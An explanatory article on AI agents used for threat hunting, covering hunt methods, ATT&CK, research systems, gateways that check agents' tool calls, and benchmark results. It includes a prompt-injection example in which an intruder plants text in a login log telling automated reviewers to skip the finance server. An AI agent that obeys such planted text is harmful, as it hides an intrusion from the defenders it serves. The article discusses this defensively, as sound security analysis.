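# AI-assisted threat hunting and gateways that control AI agents' access to sensitive systems

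## Threat hunting, AI agents and access gateways explained

Threat hunting means searching an organisation's computer records for intruders that no alarm has reported. Analysts have done this largely by hand since the mid-2000s. Defenders now give part or all of the work to AI agents, which are language models that work toward a goal in steps by calling other programs and reading the results. A hunting agent needs records of who logged in where, which programs ran and what left the network, and these are among the most sensitive records an organisation has. Some organisations therefore place a gateway between the agent and the systems that hold these records. The gateway receives each of the agent's requests and allows it, narrows it, refuses it or holds it for a person to approve.

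### Hunting and the jobs next to it

A hypothetical intrusion helps distinguish threat hunting from related security work. A thief obtains the password of a clerk in a company's finance department. One night the thief logs in from outside, copies a small program from the clerk's computer to a file server, and sets the server's task scheduler to run it. For six weeks the program sends out the company's financial accounts a few bytes at a time, hidden in domain name system (DNS) lookups, which computers constantly make to turn web names into numerical addresses. Staff and administrators use all of these network features too, and no alarm goes off.

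Vulnerability finding could have started before the thief arrived. It looks for weaknesses, here a remote login that requires only a password, whether or not anyone exploits them. Alert triage would have started with an alarm. If antivirus software had flagged the copied program, an analyst would have had to decide whether to investigate. Incident response starts later still, when the defenders know or strongly suspect that they have an incident. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), a guide from the US standards institute NIST, defines an event as any observable occurrence that involves computing assets, and an incident as an occurrence that endangers information or systems without lawful authority, or that violates law or security policy. The team would respond to an incident by locking the clerk's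 account, disconnecting the server and working out what the thief had taken.

Analysts can start a threat hunt without an alarm or incident. For example, an analyst who knows that intruders sometimes copy programs between machines and run them through the task scheduler might check whether anyone is doing so on their own network.

Most of these jobs fall to the security operations centre (SOC), the team that watches for attacks, investigates them and responds. Home Office Digital's *Detecting the Unknown* (2019), a guide for British government departments, describes SOC analysts as mostly reactive, handling alerts as they arrive and following a set workflow, while hunters test their own ideas. When hunters find an intruder, they hand the case to incident response. They then turn the successful search into an automatic rule that raises an alarm if the same behaviour recurs. Triage handles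 these extra alarms, so the hunters can look for something else.

### Where the practice came from

Threat hunting makes sense only if some intruders are already inside the network. Cole (2016), in *Threat Hunting*, a survey report sponsored by a security vendor, called it an "absolute fact" that an organisation's network will be compromised. Lee and Lee (2016), in *The Who, What, Where, When, Why and How of Effective Threat Hunting*, likewise defined hunting as the search for adversaries who are already within the network. Home Office Digital cite figures from the security company FireEye, which put the median time from break-in to detection at 101 days for 2017 and reported that victims had detected only 62% of intrusions themselves. These figures are nine years old and come from one company, so they are more useful for explaining why hunting spread than for describing networks today.

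The term "threat hunting" is older than the market for it. Richard Bejtlich, who ran incident response at General Electric, traced its history in TaoSecurity's *The Origin of Threat Hunting* (2017). In a 2011 magazine article, Bejtlich had urged defenders to hunt, taking the term from the US Air Force, whose teams searched their own side's networks on "hunter-killer" missions in the mid-2000s. Tony Sager, who led a vulnerability group at the National Security Agency, commented on the post that the group had moved over those years from finding weaknesses in products toward a sustained search for attackers. Its motto was "Persistent but not Pervasive". Sager explained that nobody can look everywhere all the time, so something has to guide the hunt.

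For most published methods that something is a hypothesis. Lee and Bianco (2016), in *Generating Hypotheses for Successful Threat Hunting*, called the hypothesis one of the human's key contributions. David Bianco later set out how to make one in *Hypothesis-Driven Hunting with the PEAK Framework*, a guide from the software company Splunk. The hunter starts with a topic, such as stolen data leaving the network. "Someone is stealing data" covers too much to test, so the hunter narrows it to one method and one kind of data: a threat actor may be sending out sensitive financial data through DNS. Four further details turn the sentence into a plan:

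- the actor, if the hunter has a particular one in mind;
- the behaviour, here data hidden in DNS lookups;
- the location, here the finance department's desktops and servers;
- the evidence, here DNS logs with unusually large or frequent queries, or odd query types.

Against the invented thief, that plan would have a fair chance.

A hunt that finds nothing is harder to interpret. Bianco suggests that a hunter might set a time limit, such as three days, and then conclude that the activity is probably not happening. Home Office Digital is more cautious because failing to prove a hypothesis does not confirm that the network is clean. The data may be missing, or the tools may be too weak to show the pattern, so its guide recommends testing the hypothesis again as the team's capability grows. This caution is safer because if the file server's DNS logs never reached the analysts, the search would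 find nothing even if the thief were still active.

Bianco has since said that hypotheses alone are not enough, according to TechTarget's *Splunk details Sqrrl 'screw-ups' that hampered threat hunting*. The PEAK framework adds baseline hunts, in which the analyst establishes what is normal and then examines departures from it, and model-assisted hunts, which use machine learning to find leads.

Practitioners of that period also agreed that no one could fully automate threat hunting. Lee and Lee held that it would always need analysts with "instincts and inquisitive minds". Home Office Digital attributed the limit more specifically to the reliance of 2019 technology on rules and signatures. Language models do not depend on these in the same way, so that reason no longer applies, but this does not show that models hunt well.

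### ATT&CK, a shared vocabulary for attacks

A hypothesis has to name a behaviour, but for a long time defenders had no common names for what attackers do. In 2013 MITRE, an American non-profit that does research for the government, ran an exercise in which one team attacked a network and another defended it. The observers saw that the attacking team was not behaving like real attackers, but the observers had no shared language to explain the problem, according to Help Net Security's *MITRE ATT&CK project leader on why the framework remains vital*. The exercise ended with a spreadsheet of intrusion techniques, which MITRE later released to the public as ATT&CK.

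MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions* explain the two main levels of ATT&CK. A tactic is the attacker's goal, such as obtaining passwords, and a technique is a way to achieve it, such as copying them out of a computer's memory. The October 2026 version, described in MITRE's *Updates* (2026), lists 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques for business networks.

Hunters prefer to look for techniques because attackers find them hard to change. A list of known malicious files is easy to search for, but an attacker can evade it by altering a single bit of a file, which gives the file a new fingerprint. In *TTP-Based Hunting*, MITRE's manual, Daszczyszak, Ellis and colleagues (2019) argue that any system, including Windows, offers a limited number of ways to reach a given goal, so attackers must either use these or work hard to invent new ones. One of their examples is a search for any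 scheduled task that runs a file that has just arrived over the network's file-sharing protocol. This search would match the thief's program whatever its name or fingerprint. They also warn that ATT&CK draws on publicly reported incidents, so the techniques that appear most often in the catalogue are the ones that victims have noticed and disclosed.

### The records, and how to score a hunter

All of this depends on telemetry, the records that computers, networks and accounts produce about what happens on them: a login, the start of a program, a connection to another machine. Hunters need the ordinary records as well as the suspicious ones. Daszczyszak and colleagues point out that a sensor that stores only its own alarms is of little use to hunters, because they examine activity that nothing flagged at the time. Sensors at the edge of the network miss most of what an intruder does between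 breaking in and taking data out.

Telemetry usually goes to a security information and event management system, or SIEM, which collects it, lets analysts search it, and runs the automatic rules that raise alarms. Triage and hunting therefore often use the same tool in different ways, and both are limited by how long it keeps logs. Daszczyszak and colleagues mention a SIEM that keeps a rolling 30 days of logs. A hunter using that system who started six weeks after the invented break-in would still find the strange DNS lookups, but the records of the first login and the copied program would be gone.

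Two measures show how well a hunter has done, whether the hunter is a person or a machine. Recall is the share of malicious events that the hunter finds. Precision is the share of flagged events that really are malicious. Suppose the thief left 40 traces among ten million events, and a hunter flags 50 events, of which 30 are the thief's. Then

recall = 30 / 40 = 75%

precision = 30 / 50 = 60%.

Precision falls sharply when attacks are rare. If a rule catches the same 30 traces but also flags one in every ten thousand harmless events, it will produce about 1,000 false leads, and its precision will fall to roughly 3%. Researchers can calculate recall only where they know in advance what the attacker did, because on a live network nobody knows that the true number of traces is 40.

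### AI agents and the text they read

*A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) defines an AI agent as a system in which a language model plans, calls tools, acts on its surroundings and adapts to what happens. The survey divides an agent's work into eight stages, but many agents skip some of them. The core is a loop in which the model calls a tool and gets the result back.

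Suppose an analyst asks an agent whether anyone has misused the clerk's account. The model can only produce text, so it writes a tool call, a structured request that names an operation (search the logs) and its arguments (this account, the last 30 days). An ordinary program outside the model runs the search and adds the result to the text the model reads next. The result contains a 3 a.m. login, so the model writes another call to find out what happened in that session. This repeats until the model writes an answer instead of a call. *The Augmented Analyst* (Hubbard, 2026) contrasts this process with the scripted playbooks that SOCs have used for years, in which one unexpected input can break the whole workflow.

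An agent's autonomy, meaning how much it may do without a person, is separate from its capability. Shahriar and colleagues grade autonomy from level 0, where the agent only makes recommendations, to level 3, where it plans and acts from end to end with little or no human involvement. The same model can be used at either level. In the 274 papers they surveyed, agents built for defence had less autonomy than agents built for attack, since many defensive agents need a person's approval.

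Many agents use tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that the AI company Anthropic published in 2024. A program that offers tools under MCP lists each tool with a description and the arguments it takes, and any agent that supports the standard can call them in the same format. A SIEM might offer one tool that searches logs and another that lists accounts. Its maker writes the connection once instead of separately for each agent.

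This loop is vulnerable to prompt injection, in which someone places text in the material an agent reads and the agent follows it as an instruction. The attack works because the model receives both the analyst's instructions and the contents of a log as text, and cannot reliably tell commands from data. The thief in the example could type a message to any automated reviewer into a login form that records failed usernames, claiming that the finance server has already been checked and needs no further attention. A human analyst would find that entry very suspicious, but an agent might obey it.

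Least privilege, an old principle, limits the harm by giving a user or program only the access its task needs. An agent looking for stolen data in the finance department's DNS traffic needs to read those DNS logs, but not to open mailboxes or disable accounts. If it lacks permission to do those things, an injected instruction cannot make it do them.

### What a gateway adds

A gateway applies that principle to each tool call. It sits outside the agent, receives each call and checks it against a policy, which is a set of written rules. For example, it might allow a search of the finance department's DNS logs, but cut a search of every department's logs for the past year down to 30 days of finance logs. It might block a request to export the payroll, and hold a request to lock the clerk's account until a person approves it. The gateway works only if the agent has no other route to the same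 systems.

Traditional firewalls and ordinary API gateways do part of this job. A traditional firewall filters traffic mainly by network address, port and protocol. It can stop the agent from reaching the payroll server, but if the agent is allowed to connect to the SIEM, the firewall can barely distinguish a search for one login from a download of the entire archive. An ordinary API gateway (application programming interface, the means by which programs send each other requests) checks the caller's credentials and passes the request to the right service. The hunting agent's credentials remain genuine even after an attacker's text has taken over its reasoning, so a gateway for agents also has to examine the operation, its arguments and the task it is meant to serve. Vendors sell products that combine these functions, so a product's label doesn't reliably show which checks it makes.

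Safety training changes the model itself, which makes it more likely to refuse harmful requests but does not guarantee that it will. Drawing on several studies, Shahriar and colleagues report that this training does not reliably carry over once a model has tools, memory and autonomy. A gateway with fixed rules applies the same decision to the same call, whatever the model has read. But if the policy allows a search, the gateway will allow it even when the agent is serving an intruder instead of the analyst.

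### Why hunting and gateways belong together

Least privilege is hard to apply to threat hunting because nobody can list the necessary permissions beforehand. Home Office Digital describe hunters who pivot from each discovery to the next and follow the investigation wherever it leads within their scope. A search that begins in DNS logs may lead to a server, then to a clerk's account and email. An agent with narrow access will be unable to follow such a search, but one with broad access can read much of the organisation's private business, and it reads text that intruders may have written to manipulate it. A gateway can widen or withhold access as the hunt proceeds, provided that someone can write a policy that distinguishes a justified pivot from one an intruder has induced.

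Gateways can also support threat hunting. A gateway can record which agent made each call, with what arguments, and whether the policy allowed it, and defenders can search this log as they would any other telemetry. A hypothesis in Bianco's form might be that injected text has led an agent to read payroll records outside its task. The evidence would be calls for payroll data soon after the agent had read a document from outside the company, or a series of denied requests followed by a slightly different one that the gateway allowed.

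## How an AI-assisted hunt works

An AI-assisted hunt goes through the same stages as a manual one. The hunter forms a hypothesis, turns it into database queries, reads the results, links them to other records and revises the hypothesis, often several times. Language models can now do some or all of these steps. Most of the published evidence on how they do so comes from system designs that researchers tested on recorded attacks and public reports rather than on live networks.

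A hypothetical hunt for stolen administrator passwords shows the stages. Administrators can log in to almost every machine, so an intruder with one of their passwords can move between machines without malware, and each login looks valid. Suppose a security company publishes a report on a group that copies administrators' passwords from the memory of one infected computer and uses them to log in to servers. A hunter at another company wants to know whether the group has been in that company's network.

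### From a threat report to a hypothesis

Threat reports can run to dozens of pages and mix attackers' methods with file fingerprints, network addresses and narrative. A language model can easily summarise one, but the hunter needs a hypothesis to test. *Evidence-Grounded Retrieval for Investigation Hunt Lead Generation from CTI Reports* (Prakash, Nour and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways an automatically written hypothesis can fail. The model may invent a technique or fingerprint that is not in the report. It may propose a search of records that the organisation does not keep. It may also read the report without considering earlier reports that an experienced hunter would remember.

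Their system, AHLERT, deals with these problems through retrieval, looking up relevant material and giving it to the model before it writes. AHLERT splits the new report into passages and searches a library of older reports for passages with a similar meaning, even if the wording differs. It also follows links in a graph that connects attacker groups, tools and ATT&CK techniques. In the paper's example, a passage about a scheduled task leads to the matching technique, then to the group APT41, and then to other techniques and a malicious program linked to that group. A search for similar passages alone could miss those connections.

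The model also receives a list of the defender's machines and services. Each hypothesis must name something on that list and either an ATT&CK technique or a known vulnerability. A second pass discards drafts that no retrieved passage supports, merges duplicates and ranks the rest. If the check against the defender's list would remove every draft, AHLERT keeps them all, so a hunter may still receive hypotheses that nobody can test on that network. In the credentials hunt, a good hypothesis might be: "Search for administrator accounts that logged in to more than ten machines from a computer outside the IT department in the last 30 days."

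Prakash and colleagues tested AHLERT with three small language models on four reports about APT41. They scored the hypotheses against a reference list using F1, which combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1. The average rose from 0.36 for the models alone to 0.85 with AHLERT. However, the expert who made the reference list had started from the output of one of the three models running under AHLERT, so that model's score of 1.00 was to be expected. The other two scored 0.78 and 0.76, up from 0.22 and 0.26.

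Even this gain probably overstates the benefit to a hunter. A program counted a hypothesis as correct if its meaning was close enough to an entry on the list, and the list followed AHLERT's own format. When a human expert rated the same two models' hypotheses against the source reports, AHLERT improved their scores by only about three points out of 100.

A hypothesis can also come from the state of the defender's own systems. In *APThreatHunter*, Abdelwahed, Shafee and Espasa (2025) use automated planning, a branch of AI that searches for sequences of actions that lead from a starting state to a goal. Their planner starts from a system's current state and works out what harm an attacker could do and how. They tested it on real Android malware and argue that it eliminates the analyst's bias. That claim seems too strong, because a planner can combine only the actions that someone has described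 to it, and that person may share the analyst's blind spots.

### From the hypothesis to a query

The agent next has to express the hypothesis in the SIEM's query language. In Microsoft's Kusto Query Language (KQL), a first query for the credentials hunt could look like this:

```
DeviceLogonEvents
| where Timestamp > ago(30d)
| where ActionType == "LogonSuccess" and IsLocalAdmin == true
| summarize Machines = dcount(DeviceName) by AccountName, RemoteIP
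| where Machines > 10
```

The query takes 30 days of successful administrator logins, counts how many machines each account reached from each network address, and keeps the combinations with more than ten. Suppose it returns three rows, and the agent looks up which computer each address belongs to:

| Account | Logged in from | Machines reached |
|---|---|---|
| backup-service | the backup server | 212 |
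| okafor-admin | Okafor's own workstation | 31 |
| okafor-admin | a laptop in the finance department | 14 |

An automatic rule with the same threshold would raise three alarms. The agent can first look for an explanation for each row. The backup account copies files from every machine at night, which the agent can check against the backup schedule. Okafor looks after servers in IT, so connecting to 31 machines from the usual workstation is normal. The agent finds no explanation for the finance laptop, so it next looks up what happened on that laptop in the hour before the first of those 14 logins.

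Language models can write a query that runs without errors but answers the wrong question. Microsoft recommends that customers validate complex queries from its hunting tools, meaning those that join, filter and aggregate several tables. It also warns that "logins" could mean logins to devices or to cloud services. These can be stored in different tables, so if an intruder used Okafor's password only in the cloud, the query above would return nothing suspicious, just as it would on a clean network.

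### Linking events by cause

To find out how the laptop came to use Okafor's password, the agent needs a record of which event caused which. Some monitoring software keeps such a record, called provenance, which logs how programs, files and network connections affect one another. Each entry has the form (u, v, r, t), meaning that u did r to v at time t. For example, a word processor (u) started (r) a second program (v) at 14:02 (t). The entries form a graph that an investigator can follow backwards from a suspicious event to its origin.

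In practice the graph quickly becomes too large to follow. A web browser that has been open all day may have touched thousands of files, and any of them could be a cause of what it did next. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2026) call this dependency explosion in *The Case for LLM-Enhanced Backward Tracking*. They add that existing methods produce many false positives because they usually cannot tell an attacker's intent from an administrator's routine work. This is especially hard when the attacker is using stolen administrator credentials.

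*LLM-driven Provenance Forensics for Threat Investigation and Detection* (Mukherjee and Kantarcioglu, 2025) describes ProvSEEK, a system that leaves the graph in an ordinary database and has a language model direct the search. ProvSEEK first retrieves passages from threat reports and extracts the programs, files and addresses to look for. A planning agent then breaks the analyst's question into steps and chooses from a fixed set of tools. The agent fills in a short form with the database, the type of item and its label, and prepared templates turn the form into a query. The templates search for a file by its full path and by its name alone, in case the attacker moved it. They also merge repeated events into one record with a count, because a single query can otherwise return far more text than the model can read.

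An investigation agent links the results. If information is missing, a follow-up agent plans further queries, up to a fixed limit. For example, if the records show that a program wrote a file but its network connections remain unclear, the follow-up agent requests those next. Before ProvSEEK shows an item to the analyst, it has to find a matching record in the database, which makes it hard for the model to invent a program or file. This check cannot catch a wrong interpretation of a real event, because a matching record proves that a program ran but the model still has to judge whether it was malicious.

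In the credentials hunt, an agent of this kind would start from the 14 logins and trace them to the program on the laptop that made them. Earlier records might show that an email attachment started the program, which then read the part of memory where Windows keeps passwords. They might also show that Okafor had logged in to the laptop that week to fix a printer, which left the password in its memory. The hunt began as a check for anyone using a stolen administrator password, but these findings would change the hypothesis, and the agent would now need to find out who else logged in to that laptop after the attachment ran.

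Mukherjee and Kantarcioglu tested ProvSEEK on six sets of logs from exercises run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, in which a team of attackers broke into monitored computers. Its precision ranged from 0.65 to 0.90 and its recall from 0.77 to 0.92. A simpler agent without the investigation and follow-up tools scored between 0.50 and 0.60 on both measures, so those tools seem to help. The researchers did not test whether hostile text in the logs could mislead ProvSEEK.

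### Gaps, context and teams of agents

Provenance works only while the records survive, and careful intruders delete logs. A language model can guess what happened in the gap, but *HunterAgent* (2026) warns that a single invented link ruins the whole investigation report, because the report's findings have to pass an audit. In that design, the model proposes links and a conventional program with fixed rules decides which to accept. An auditor can then check the reason for each accepted link, but the system will leave out some true links for lack of proof.

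Other errors occur because the model lacks context. An agent without access to the backup schedule, for example, will flag 212 logins at 2 a.m. as suspicious. *Know the Normal, Track the Attack* (2026) attributes much of the unreliability of such investigations to this problem. Its system, ANCHOR, collects unusual events from different periods into queues and gives the model a description of the network's normal activity. It also keeps a memory of the case so far and applies a confidence check to what it adds. On six DARPA datasets, ANCHOR generally recovered more traces of the attacks than earlier provenance systems, and investigating a full day of records cost a few dollars in model fees.

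Some designs divide the work among several agents, partly because a long investigation contains more detail than one agent can handle well at once. *ProvAgent* (2026) uses an Analyst, an Investigator and a Reporter. The Investigator takes one confirmed sign of compromise at a time, works out which stage of the attack it belongs to and sends new clues back to the Analyst. Each clue must give a reason for suspicion and the exact identifier of an item in the graph, so the Analyst can look the item up directly. The Reporter writes up the collected evidence for human readers.

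According to Shahriar and colleagues, dividing work this way lets agents specialise and work in parallel, but makes it harder to trace a mistake to any one of them. The division is also less of a safeguard than the agents' titles suggest. ProvSEEK's "safety auditor", for instance, is a language model prompted to play that role. If the investigator and auditor use the same model, they may well make the same mistake, so it makes sense to keep checks like ProvSEEK's database lookup outside the model.

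### How the hunt ends

If the agent finds an intruder, the hunter passes the case to incident response with the chain of events and the records that support it. In the credentials hunt, the case would include the laptop, the attachment, Okafor's account and the 14 machines.

A hunt that finds nothing needs as much documentation as one that finds something, because its value depends on where the agent looked. For example, the agent might report that no administrator account matched the pattern in the last 30 days, but that 60 of the company's 1,000 servers had sent no login records. The hunter can then decide whether those 60 servers matter.

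Microsoft's Security Analyst Agent attaches its plan and data queries to its reports, so a colleague can check whether the search could have found the intruder. This is especially useful when the user hasn't specified a data source. The agent then tries one and switches to another if the data are missing or it lacks permission, so a hunter who doesn't check may be mistaken about which records it searched.

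Hunts can also end in a detection rule. Many defenders write such rules in Sigma, a format that software can convert into queries for different SIEMs. *From Threat Intelligence to Detection* (Ghaffarzadegan, Nour et al., 2026) cites an earlier study that found Sigma rules for only 60 of 193 ATT&CK patterns. The paper's system, AUTOSIGMA, writes new rules from threat reports. It divides the reported attack into single steps, fills in missing details from ATT&CK and a public database of vulnerabilities, and for each step finds the most similar existing rule to use as a template. One language model drafts the rule and a second criticises it, and they repeat this until the draft passes.

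Ghaffarzadegan and colleagues tested AUTOSIGMA on security blogs and on reports about three well-known attacker groups. They report that it produced more valid and relevant rules than language models alone or an earlier system. But a valid rule that closely matches a report can still raise thousands of false alarms on a particular network. For example, a rule for the credentials hunt that didn't exclude the backup account would raise a false alarm every night. Defenders can catch this problem by running a new rule on old logs before they switch it on. AUTOSIGMA also offers no protection against fake reports, because it treats every report as authentic.

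### What the person still decides

Organisations can delegate different amounts of this work to AI. At the most limited level, the AI only suggests queries. For example, a user of Microsoft's query assistant can type "Get all alerts involving user admin123" and receive a KQL query. The user still chooses what to hunt for, checks that the query matches the question, decides whether to run it and interprets the results. This mainly helps people who know what they are looking for but have not learned the query language.

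The AI can also run the queries while a person directs the hunt. Microsoft's Threat Hunting Agent, which the company released in preview in December 2025, works this way. The hunter asks a question in ordinary language and receives an answer with the query, its results and recommendations. The hunter decides which lead to follow and when to stop. However, the query has usually run before anyone reads it, so the hunter has to deliberately check it afterwards.

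Finally, the AI can run the whole hunt. Microsoft's Security Analyst Agent can take a single request, such as to check whether anyone has gained extra privileges and then opened sensitive data. It may ask a question to narrow the task, then plans and carries out the analysis and returns a ranked list of findings. The Dynamic Threat Detection Agent does not need a request. *Announcing public preview* (scottfreitas, 2026), a post on Microsoft's Defender blog, describes it as an "always on" agent that searches for hidden threats and raises its own alerts, with an explanation and suggested remedies. People decide whether to use such an agent, which records it may read and what to do about its findings.

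With full delegation, people no longer see the leads that the agent drops. If the agent had dismissed the finance laptop because Okafor is an administrator and administrators log in to many machines, the hunter would have received a report with no findings. The hunter would have noticed the mistake only by reading the intermediate results. In the first two arrangements, the hunter would have seen the laptop's row in the table.

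Permission to run a search is separate from permission to act on the results. An agent could run the whole credentials hunt and still need a person's approval to lock Okafor's account. Locking it would also lock out the real Okafor during an emergency.

### Filtering before the language model reads anything

The credentials hunt began with a specific hypothesis, which kept the number of records small. Agents that watch a whole network have far more records to process. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) cites practitioners' reports that the SIEMs of large companies take in tens to hundreds of billions of events a day. No language model can read all of those events at a reasonable cost, which is why many designs use a cheaper statistical filter first.

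Sahay, Eapen and colleagues (2026), in *Policy-Guided Threat Hunting*, built a filter of this kind for Splunk, a widely used SIEM. Its first part is an autoencoder, a small neural network that compresses data and then tries to reconstruct it. They train it only on harmless traffic, so it reconstructs normal traffic well and unusual traffic badly. The anomaly score is the average squared difference between the original values x and the reconstructed values x̂:

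anomaly score = (1/n) × Σ (xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)²

The n values summarise the ports used and the number of bytes sent in each direction over five minutes of traffic. A second neural network, trained with rewards for correct decisions and penalties for mistakes, separately labels each five-minute window 1 (contain) or 0 (allow). The framework multiplies this label by the anomaly score to get a priority. Windows labelled 0 therefore get a priority of zero, however high their anomaly score, and the others go forward in order of their score.

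Language model agents then examine the highest-priority traffic. One assesses the risk and writes a Splunk query, and another names the likely ATT&CK technique. The framework replaces real network addresses with placeholders so that an outside AI company doesn't see them, and restores the addresses before a human analyst runs the query. The analyst decides whether to block the traffic.

On a public training dataset, the agents labelled one machine's traffic as critical and said the machine was communicating with an attacker. The resulting query showed a burst of 1,000 network events, mostly DNS lookups, in less than four minutes. This falls short of confirmation, although Sahay and colleagues treat it as such. The flagged traffic went to an internal address, and a busy server using the company's own DNS server could produce a similar burst. An analyst would need to see which names the machine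 had looked up.

The choice of penalties strongly affects what the filter catches. On simulated traffic, a version that penalised missed attacks most heavily had a recall of 99.8% and a precision of 64%. A version that penalised false alarms most heavily reached 98% precision, but its recall fell to 50%. The first version is the better filter, since the language model can correct a false alarm but never receives an attack that the filter has dropped.

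Sahay and colleagues report that every version cut the traffic sent to the language model by 63–65%. This is hard to reconcile with the other figures, because the first version should have flagged about three times as much as the second. Removing two thirds of a billion events would still leave more than 300 million.

The simulated attacks were port scans and floods of traffic, which are conspicuous. The intruder with Okafor's password would use ordinary ports and send ordinary amounts of data, so this filter would probably let the logins through. Catching them requires different measurements, such as how often an account logs in from a computer it has never used.

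### Why rare attacks swamp a good detector

Even a filter with the right measurements loses precision when attacks are rare, a difficulty called the base-rate problem. Suppose a company has 100,000 login records, of which 100 belong to an intruder. A detector has 95% recall and wrongly flags only 1% of harmless records. Then

true flags = 95% of 100 = 95

false flags = 1% of 99,900 = 999

precision = 95 / (95 + 999) ≈ 9%.

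The detector rarely misclassifies a record, but harmless records outnumber malicious ones 999 to 1, so its 1,094 flags include about ten false ones for each real one. Ndichu and colleagues credit Axelsson with formalising this problem for intrusion detection and call it a main cause of alert fatigue, in which analysts overwhelmed by false alarms start to miss real ones.

A slower AI check could examine just those 1,094 flags. Let s be the share of malicious flags that it keeps and f the share of harmless flags that it wrongly keeps. The precision after both stages is

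precision = 95s / (95s + 999f).

If the second check keeps 90% of the malicious flags, about 86 remain. The table shows how few harmless flags it could then let through:

| Precision wanted | Harmless flags it may keep, out of 999 | How many times likelier it must be to keep a malicious flag than a harmless one |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 86 (8.6%) | 11 |
| 80% | 21 (2.1%) | 42 |
| 90% | 9 or 10 (1%) | 95 |

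At 80% precision, the analyst would receive about 107 flags instead of 1,094, and four out of five would be real. Overall recall would fall to 85.5% (95% × 90%), because the second check would miss a tenth of what the first one caught.

The second check is also harder than the first, because the 999 harmless records that reach it already looked malicious. They are records of events such as backup jobs, administrators working late, or someone borrowing a colleague's computer. A model that wrongly flags 2% of ordinary records may wrongly flag a much larger share of these. The second check needs evidence that the first detector did not have, such as the backup schedule or the chain of programs behind a login. If both stages use only the time and the number of machines, they will tend to make the same mistakes.

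Real attacks can be much rarer than one record in a thousand. Ndichu and colleagues cite measurements from one SOC where only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to real attacks, even though a detector had already flagged these records. To reach 80% precision on those alerts, a check that judged each one separately would have to be about 40,000 times as likely to keep a real attack as a false alarm.

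Time is also a constraint. ProvSEEK averaged 14 to 23 minutes per query with language models from 2024 and 2025. At 14 minutes each, an agent would take nearly eleven days to do 1,094 separate investigations one after another. Newer models and parallel work would shorten this, but each investigation would still cost money.

Grouping related flags helps with both problems. An intruder's 95 flags are likely to involve the same few accounts and machines, while many of the 999 false ones will be scattered across the company. An agent that first groups flags by account, machine and cause might have only a few dozen cases to investigate, with several pieces of evidence in each. It also doesn't need to recognise all 95 malicious records, because one well-supported case is enough to start an incident response. However, harmless activity forms groups too. The backup account's 212 logins would make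 the largest group, and the agent would need to know the backup schedule to dismiss it.

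## Tests of AI hunters on recorded attacks

Most tests of AI hunters use recorded attacks, so that researchers can calculate recall. Someone attacks a set of monitored computers, saves the logs and labels the malicious events. An agent then searches the logs, and a program compares its answers with the labels. The best score was under 4% in one 2026 test and over 90% in another, both from versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus. Most of that gap probably comes from differences in the tasks the agents were given.

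### Searching Windows logs without a question

*Cyber Defense Benchmark* (Chona, Kozlov and Kumar, 2026) sets the task most like a real hunt. It uses 106 attack procedures from a public collection of recordings. Each procedure is a short series of actions that achieves one thing for the attacker, such as copying passwords out of memory. A program joins the procedures into longer campaigns, shifts their times and replaces the names of users and machines. Jacobs (2026), in *AI Models Struggle to Defend Against Cyberattacks*, explains that the random machine names and network addresses keep models from relying on memorised data.

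Each agent received a database of 75,000 to 135,000 Windows log records, which it could search in SQL, the standard language for databases. According to Black Hat MEA's *Why AI isn’t ready to replace cybersecurity jobs*, the agent also received a threat briefing and could make up to 50 queries. It had to submit the exact timestamp of every malicious event. Nobody told it how many there were or gave it questions that pointed to them.

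In April 2026 Chona and colleagues reported results for five models on 26 campaigns. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, correctly flagging 3.8% of the malicious events on average. No run of any model found all of these events. The researchers set a pass mark of 50% recall in every ATT&CK tactic, which they consider the minimum for letting an agent work in a SOC unsupervised. Opus 4.6 reached 50% in 5 of 13 tactics. GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and Kimi K2.5 did not reach it in any. Human hunters might also miss the pass mark.

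Black Hat MEA reports that some models also stopped making progress before using all their queries because they treated the task as complete. On a real network, such an agent could submit a confident report that covers only a small part of an intrusion.

### 3.8% or 46%

Simbian, the security company that developed the benchmark, publicised a much higher figure from a larger test of 11 models. Its press release reported that Opus 4.6 detected an average of 46% of attack evidence per tactic. Black Hat MEA reports that in the larger test the model had a coverage score of 0.46 and found 4.49% of the flags, which are the malicious events to find. MSSP Alert's *AI Models Can Attack, But Can They Defend?* reports the 46% and also quotes Simbian's chief executive as saying that the best model scored only 4.49%.

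The lower figures are ordinary recall, calculated over all events. The 46% is an average across tactics, so a tactic with five events counts as much as one with five thousand. This difference alone does not explain the gap. Jacobs reports that the model flagged 63% of events in its best tactic and 25% in Collection (gathering data before stealing it), apparently its worst. If the model flagged at least 25% of the events in every tactic, it would have flagged at least 25% of all events.

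The 46% is therefore probably a share of something larger than events, such as attack steps, with a step counted as detected if the agent flags any one of its events. If an attack has ten steps and leaves 1,000 events, an agent that flags 40 events from five of the steps has found 4% of the events and half of the steps. Simbian's release does not define "attack evidence", so this explanation is a guess.

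If it is right, the 3.8% understates how useful the agents were. A team that learns of half the steps in an attack knows it has an intruder and can start incident response. It would still have to find the other steps, since any of them might have left the attacker a way back in. Neither figure counts harmless events that the agents flagged by mistake, so neither shows how much of an analyst's time those false alarms would waste.

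Simbian also has a commercial interest in the result. It sells AI agents for security operations, and in its release it recommends that defenders surround a model with a "harness", software that supplies context and organises the investigation. The tests ran the models in a simple loop without one. Simbian says it has reached 95% accuracy in customers' networks with some of these techniques. That figure can't be compared with the 3.8%, because accuracy and recall are different measures.

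### Answering questions about a known break-in

In July 2026, *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) gave agents a much more guided task. It used version 1 of Boss of the SOC (BOTS v1), a public contest from Splunk. The contest's logs cover two incidents at the fictional Wayne Enterprises, a website defacement and a Cerber ransomware infection. Contestants answer 31 scored questions worth 10,300 points in total.

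The agents could search the logs in Splunk, run their own programs, and make a limited number of lookups about suspicious files, domain names and web pages. A keyword filter kept published solutions out of the web results. After a wrong answer, the agent saw a hint, which reduced the points it could still earn. For 23 of the 31 questions, it also received the official answers to earlier questions, because the contest's questions build on each other. Kassianik and colleagues acknowledge that receiving these answers makes the task closer to follow-up analysis than to reconstructing an incident from scratch.

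Claude Opus 4.8 earned 93.9% of the points, averaged over three attempts at each question. GPT-5.6 Terra earned 92.1%, GPT-5.6 Sol 91.4% and Claude Fable 5 88.4%.
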